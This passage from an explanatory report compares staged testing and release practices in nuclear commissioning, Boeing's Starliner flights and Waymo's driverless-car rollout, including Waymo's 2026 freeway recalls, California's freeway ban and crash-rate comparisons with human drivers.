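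Power ascension follows the same pattern, with pauses at levels such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells inspectors to confirm that the operator has extrapolated its results so far, compared them with the plant's predicted performance, and decided that it is reasonable and prudent to continue to at least the next level.

The operator approves the test programme and remains responsible for safety. In some countries the regulator also approves the programme and sets the hold points. The operator there needs the regulator's agreement, sometimes a formal approval, to go past each one. Typical hold points are fuel loading, first criticality and power ascension.

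If a test fails, the team records the failure and corrects it, or asks for permission to accept the result. The IAEA lets some open issues wait until the next stage if reviewers have agreed. It also asks for a list of any pass marks that must change because the plant can't meet them, and a process for authorising each change. This flexibility is probably unavoidable in a project with thousands of tests, but it gives a team under pressure a way to turn a failure into a pass, so the reviewer needs to check whether the old pass mark was wrong or only hard to meet.

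The IAEA also warns that an earlier test result may stop being valid even if nobody modifies the equipment. A pump can deteriorate while idle, or nearby construction can affect it. A test may also require bypassing a safety interlock, so the procedure has to include restoring the interlock and checking that everything is back to normal. Two reactors of the same design at one site each need the full set of tests, since a valve can be badly fitted even when the design is correct.

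The IAEA rules out any commissioning test of a nuclear plant that engineers haven't analysed and found safe, that falls outside the assumptions of the safety analysis, or that might damage the plant. Commissioning can therefore confirm how the plant behaves in normal operation and in milder disturbances, but the case that it would survive a severe accident depends largely on analysis.

### Starliner's first flight

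Boeing designed Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. The programme had sensible stages: ground tests, an uncrewed flight, a crewed test flight, and then regular missions. The uncrewed flight launched on 20 December 2019 and was supposed to dock with the station.

Starliner was meant to set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket during the last part of the countdown. According to The Space Review, the software included the instruction to read the time but not the requirement to wait until then. It read the time too early, so the capsule's clock was 11 hours off. After leaving the rocket, the capsule skipped the engine burn that should have put it on course for the station, and mission managers had to abandon the docking. The Mars Polar Lander's software was also missing a similar instruction to wait.

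Because of this mistake, engineers searched the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found a second error, in the sequence that separates the capsule before re-entry from the service module, which carries most of the spacecraft's engines. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that this error could have caused catastrophic damage to the capsule. The engineers corrected it in time, and Starliner landed safely on 22 December. Boeing's Jim Chilton later said he didn't think they would have found the second error if they hadn't gone looking because of the first.

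Boeing had tested Starliner's software in pieces, each covering one part of the mission. One test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the wrong time on the capsule's clock would have had a visible effect, according to UPI (2020). Aerospace America reports that Boeing had sent Starliner's computers to the rocket's maker in Denver to test how the capsule and rocket would work together during launch.

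Splitting the mission this way makes each phase a layer in time. The launch phase has to guarantee a correct clock, which the next phase assumes. A test that starts after separation needs an initial time, and if testers supply the right one, the test will pass even if the clock is wrong at the end of launch.

Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said cost wasn't the reason for splitting the tests. A complete run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours, and engineers thought they could do more testing in smaller pieces. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* reports that the company considered this approach "adequate and comprehensive" at the time. The reasoning has some merit, since short tests let engineers try many more faults and unusual conditions, but the engineers also needed at least some complete runs. A cheaper check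 would have been to save the software's state at the end of each piece and use it to start the next.

The second error went undetected partly because Boeing tested the software against a substitute for the real service module. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that the substitute was a flawed emulator, a program that imitates other equipment. The test therefore checked whether two pieces of Boeing's work agreed with each other.

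NASA and Boeing jointly investigated these two errors and a third problem, radio interference that made it hard for controllers to command the capsule. For the software errors alone, they called for 61 corrective actions, including better reviews, checks of the software whenever the hardware design changes, and end-to-end tests with realistic simulators. NASA also found weaknesses in its own oversight. It planned to place staff with Boeing's software team and to re-examine the evidence that software controlled each known hazard. It classed the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004.

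By July 2020 the investigation had produced 80 recommendations. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including calls for more tests of hardware and software together, and 10 concerned software (Via Satellite, 2020). Boeing and NASA also planned to repeat the flight without a crew.

Because of the staging, nobody was aboard when the clock failed, and astronauts did not fly until after another test flight. But a longer test on the ground would have revealed the clock error for less money. An uncrewed flight is also a poor substitute for ground tests because the second error might have destroyed the capsule before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

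The repeat flight reached the station in May 2022, and two astronauts flew on Starliner in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as they approached the station, and NASA later brought the capsule back without the astronauts. NASA (2026) gave that flight its most serious mishap classification, although the crew regained control before docking and nobody was hurt. NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, concludes that NASA was initially overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and used parts that had flown before. As a result, NASA accepted unrealistic schedules for launches and flight tests. The successful repeat flight led to a crewed flight without revealing how the propulsion system would behave on that mission.

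### Applying these procedures to frequent releases

All three fields add risk gradually, record exactly what they tested and involve someone outside the development team in the decision to continue. Developers of autonomous systems can copy these habits fairly easily, but they will struggle more with the time each decision takes.

If commissioning a reactor takes a year and the plant then runs for 60, testing takes up less than 2% of its life. If the yard truck's developers release new software every month and acceptance takes three weeks, each version spends almost as long in acceptance as in use. A fix for a dangerous fault also takes three weeks to reach the truck after the developers finish it. The developers can automate many of the tests, but a reviewer still needs time to understand the results.

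Aviation assurance also rests on assumptions that autonomous systems don't satisfy. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that aviation's assurance methods suit functions with predictable behaviour and limited automation, and rely on handing control to a pilot when something goes wrong. A yard truck with nobody aboard has no pilot to take over. The paper adds that strict boundaries around machine-learning components are difficult to enforce, because developers use these components for behaviour they can't fully specify. DO-297's separate acceptance of modules and applications depends on such boundaries.

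Developers could adapt the procedures by letting different layers change at different rates. The yard truck's developers could put the brakes, speed limiter and obstacle stopping through slow, thorough acceptance and rarely change them, while updating the route follower every month. The X-62A's software likewise changed quickly while the protection around it stayed in place.

The lower layers can't prevent every failure, such as stopping on a railway crossing, so each new route follower still needs its own review. The reviewer must also be able to delay a release. NASA had that power over Starliner but still accepted unrealistic schedules. A team with monthly releases will face the same schedule pressure every month.

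## Staged release of driverless cars

Waymo runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis and decides for itself when most new software is ready for them. It has published its method for deciding this. One feature, freeway driving, has gone through every stage of that method and then been withdrawn.

### Hardware, behaviour and operations

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides Waymo's technology into three layers. Each is much broader than a layer in a typical stack, and the third consists mostly of people.

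The hardware layer covers the vehicle, its brakes and steering, its sensors and its computers. Waymo specifies duplicate braking and steering actuators because no driver is aboard to brake or steer manually if one fails. A second computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The required sensor range depends on the car's speed, as it does for the yard truck.

The behaviour layer is the driving software. Waymo assesses whether it avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys the rules of the road. Besides testing set scenarios, engineers replay recorded drives with the new software in control. If a human driver took over during the original drive, the engineers simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The result depends partly on how they expect other road users would have reacted.

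The operations layer includes maintenance, incident response and remote assistance. Remote staff can send a car information about an unusual scene or a command to pull over, but they can't steer it. On-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour.

In a new place or new conditions, people first drive the cars. The software then drives with a trained operator at the wheel, and finally with nobody at the wheel. Each new software version, major hardware change, significant widening of the operational design domain or removal of the operator needs its own readiness decision. Removing the operator gets the most detailed review, and driverless service then starts on a small scale. By September 2020, Waymo's software had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, including 74,000 driverless miles.

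### Twelve criteria for approval

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the criteria that Waymo applies to each release.

| Criterion | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced risks that exceed their targets |
| Cybersecurity | They have assessed possible attacks and dealt with serious weaknesses |
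| Verification and validation | Requirements have passed their tests, or someone has assessed the risk of each gap |
| Collision avoidance | The software responds well enough to other people's dangerous moves, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Estimated crash rates compare acceptably with human rates at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars stay within target rates |
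| Rules of the road | The software passes tests of traffic rules and meets targets for the most important ones |
| Vulnerable road users | It behaves acceptably near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Tests cover the foreseeable situations most likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers have judged each bug by its worst plausible outcome and decided what to do about it |
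| Risk management | Managers have reviewed the larger remaining risks, and engineers are resolving them on time |
| Field safety | Staff monitor the cars in service and can suspend all or part of the service |

Some of these criteria conflict. A car that stops whenever its confidence is low will do well on several of them but badly on impeded progress, and a car stopped on a freeway is a hazard.

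Each assessment method has an owner who reports on the release. A committee of senior managers combines the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides whether to release. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, update the fleet in phases, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits how much harm an undetected fault can do. Suppose a fault causes a serious crash once in a million miles on average. If the board allows 100,000 miles before the next review, the chance of such a crash within those miles is about 10%.

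Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo assesses but not what results it would accept. The people who write Waymo's safety case don't run the assessments, which helps guard against wishful thinking, but both groups work for the company that wants to release the software.

### Freeway driving from first tests to public service

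By January 2024, Waymo had driven millions of miles on freeways in cars and heavy trucks with a trained operator aboard. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced the next stage, driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for employees only.

Waymo did not open freeway trips to public riders until November 2025. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* describes a gradual rollout in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company based its decision on millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests, along with other tests and preparations for running the service.

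The sequence was sensible, and nearly two years is a long trial by software industry standards. But a million miles on open freeways provide very little evidence about how a car behaves when workers have closed a lane with cones.

Waymo knew this was a weak point. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that crashes there are more severe. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

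### Closed lanes

Five months later, Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones. The best account of the first incidents is the recall report that Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, NHTSA, 2026). For the later incidents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the company's November recall documents.

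| Dates in 2026 | Recorded incidents | When Waymo restricted freeway driving | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | After a review that began on 20 April | How its cars and staff respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | 19 May | Driving software, checks for planned closures, and remote assistance |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | 11 November | Remedy still in development on 30 November |

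In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed the entry ramps. In May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. According to the June filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a conflict between two features. Moving away from a hazard is usually right, but not if it takes the car into a lane where people are working.

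Waymo's Safety Board discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Because Waymo owns all the cars, none had to go to a dealer. Engineers began installing new software on 16 June, and all the driverless cars had it by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be inside one.

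Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the cars' return to the freeways began in July, but Waymo's own filing, which is better evidence, gives the date as 25 June. The filing describes the changes to the software but gives no test results, such as how many closed lanes the new version met in trials or how many it handled correctly. The original version of the filing, which Waymo submitted on 17 June, was even vaguer, and in it the company promised an update once it had deployed the remedy.

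The incidents resumed in the autumn. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. According to Rivers, the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

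California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (quoted in Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market the same day. The ban became public on 17 November.

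The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Potter reports that this means proving the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained operators at the wheel, so the feature has gone back to the supervised stage.

Waymo may also have extended driverless freeway driving to new hardware between the two recalls. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars because only they could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, including the sixth generation. If it was also limited to cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, Waymo had given the newer cars this ability before establishing that the June remedy worked. By November, Waymo had also added Miami and Austin to the three areas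 where public freeway rides had begun.

### Narrowing the operating conditions after a flood

Waymo also withdrew permission for some driving on ordinary roads. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this behavior as a defect that affects higher-speed roads and could cause a car to lose control.

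The fault was in how the car responded to the warning. The sensors and perception software had worked, so a better detector alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

Engineers restricted the cars the same day. They used weather data and map changes to keep the cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy, and NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

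Narrowing the operational design domain is a quick and honest response to a gap in the evidence. Engineers can make a car avoid a type of road in heavy rain much faster than they can prove that it can judge the depth of water. But the restriction works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. Weather controls can keep cars off a road that floods in storms, but they wouldn't keep cars off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

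The same weakness applies to construction zones. Waymo can put planned closures on its maps, but a crew that starts work early or moves its cones will make the map wrong. Waymo would have to keep its cars off freeways to be confident of avoiding every closed freeway lane.

### Did staging fail?

The release process arguably failed, because similar incidents happened in May, after the April changes, and again in the autumn, after the June remedy. These may have been different faults with the same result, since a car can miss a ramp sign, misjudge a row of cones or rank hazards wrongly. But whichever fault was responsible, the process was supposed to establish whether the cars could handle closed lanes, and it twice let them return before they could.

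Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on too soon. Waymo updated the software. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, after numerous incidents, most of which happened after the update. The query is still open, but two disputed remedies in a year suggest a weakness in how Waymo checks its fixes.

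The opposite view is that staging limited the harm. Waymo could stop freeway driving across its whole fleet at once and keep operating on city streets, because most trips don't need freeways and it owns every car. A manufacturer that had sold the cars to the public would have had much less control. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes.

That result is reassuring, but 11 incidents are a small sample. If each had a one-in-four chance of causing a collision, all 11 would still pass without one about 4% of the time. The clean record is therefore not enough to show that entering a closed lane is nearly harmless. Workers in such a lane are on foot, close to traffic, and may not expect a car to come through the cones.

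Waymo also could have withdrawn the feature sooner in the autumn. Withdrawing a feature limits harm only if it is done promptly. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents. In November, three cars entered a closure on the 5th and three more incidents followed on the 9th, but the national pause began only on the 11th, the day of California's ban.

A rule set in advance would have made that decision easier. When the cars returned in June, the Safety Board could have announced that one more entry into a closed lane would put operators back behind the wheel on freeways. Based on the evidence in the recall documents, such a rule would have ended driverless freeway rides at the first autumn incident and prevented the ten that followed.

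The objection to a rule this strict is that it could remove a service that is safer overall than human driving. People also drive into closed lanes, sometimes drunk or looking at their phones. A fair comparison would need the number of entries per mile, or better, per closed lane encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers. The June filing doesn't include Waymo's freeway mileage, so readers can't calculate even its per-mile rate.

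Outside experts have mostly supported the ban without calling for an end to driverless service. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, who welcomed the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data still show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that they often can't understand context.

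Staging kept a faulty feature separate from the rest of the service, but it failed when Waymo had to decide whether a remedy was good enough. The failure is the more serious result, because a company that can always withdraw a feature may be tempted to reintroduce it on weaker evidence.

### The crash record

The evidence for Waymo's safety on city streets is much stronger. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has made a separate one.

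| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate figure |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes that police would normally record | Not the main measure | 68% fewer |
| Freeways | Left out of the human benchmark | Left out |

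Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be chance. The figure for all injury crashes depends more on the method, because Waymo increases the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%.

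The IIHS researchers counted crashes themselves by reading crash descriptions. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second result is evidence against the suspicion that Waymo's cars avoid crashes by braking so abruptly that other vehicles hit them.

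Results varied between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

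The two analyses aren't fully independent, because much of the driving in the IIHS study is also in Waymo's figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such studies need mileage data from the operator, so they can cover only companies that publish it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are aboard to be injured, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better.

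Both records also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to show that driverless cars match the human death rate, but that figure applies only if the software stays unchanged and no one is killed. Waymo's record justifies considerable confidence in how the company has run its street service, but rather less in any particular new release.

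It provides almost no evidence about freeways. Neither human benchmark includes them, although the Inquirer reports that they account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Even a perfect freeway benchmark would not have revealed the closed-lane problem, because the autumn incidents caused no crashes. After the IIHS study appeared, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. This is good advice for judging the fleet's overall safety, but the video from Interstate 280 showed a specific hazard that the mileage data had not.

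### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla took a different route to driverless service. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor. In January 2026, it began carrying passengers in a few cars without a monitor and kept monitors in the rest of the fleet.

Starting with a few cars limits exposure to risk, as one of Waymo's mileage caps would. But trips with a monitor are only limited evidence that the monitor can be safely removed, because the monitor may have prevented a crash. A monitor in the passenger seat can intervene in fewer ways than a driver at the wheel, so trips supervised from that seat are more like driverless service but also more dangerous.

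Outsiders can't properly compare the two companies' results. IIHS found that only Waymo had published enough mileage data for a direct comparison with human drivers. A count of Tesla's crashes means little without the distance its cars drove, split between trips with and without a monitor.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, has to stage its service differently because its taxi has no steering wheel or pedals. A trained operator can't drive the taxi, so Zoox tests its software with operators in converted Toyota SUVs that carry similar sensors. The taxi differs from the SUVs in weight and shape and steers with all four wheels, so Zoox needs new evidence for the lowest layers just as it removes the driver. Waymo can change the vehicle and remove the driver separately.

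### What the rules require before expansion

UL 4600, an autonomous vehicle standard from Underwriters Laboratories, calls for developers to produce a safety case. As Webb and colleagues explain, it deliberately doesn't prescribe a design process or a safety method. It can therefore apply to Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, but it doesn't set a mileage or crash rate that a company must reach before it starts driving on freeways. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

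California has more definite stages. According to the California DMV, Waymo received permission to test with a safety driver in 2014 and without one in October 2018. A later deployment permit allowed commercial service in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog. These conditions define an operational design domain, which Waymo needs approval to widen. It also needs the agreement of the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry the public in a wider area. One such request from Waymo included the DMV's approval of 21 November 2025 and a revised passenger safety plan.

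The state tightened its rules in April 2026. Sierra Daily News reports stricter criteria for safety readiness, new standards for remote staff and more data reporting. Emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. This protects people at a fire or a crash without relying on each car to recognise the scene. A similar electronic notice for roadworks would help with closed freeway lanes, if crews kept it up to date.

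The California DMV's earlier draft rules for heavy vehicles are an example of such criteria. Manufacturers would have to supply evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and explain why the evidence supports that claim. For systems that still need a driver ready to take over, they would also have to report test miles in the intended domain and the number of collisions in the previous year. Those two numbers alone wouldn't have revealed Waymo's problem with closed lanes, so the explanation matters more.

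The United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 also relies on a safety case, but it is still in its waiting period, and the United States is not part of the agreement behind it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as lights and brakes. In September 2025, the US Department of Transportation announced plans to adapt several of these standards to vehicles without manual controls, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lamps. The changes would make it easier to sell a vehicle like Zoox's, but they wouldn't add a test of its ability to drive.

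Federal regulators therefore control driving behaviour mainly after something has gone wrong. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall, but it doesn't approve a remedy before cars return to service, and Waymo didn't need its permission to return to freeways in June. California's November ban is much closer to a hold point in nuclear commissioning, because Waymo has to satisfy someone outside the company before it can continue. The ban applies only in California, and Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix, Austin and Miami voluntarily.
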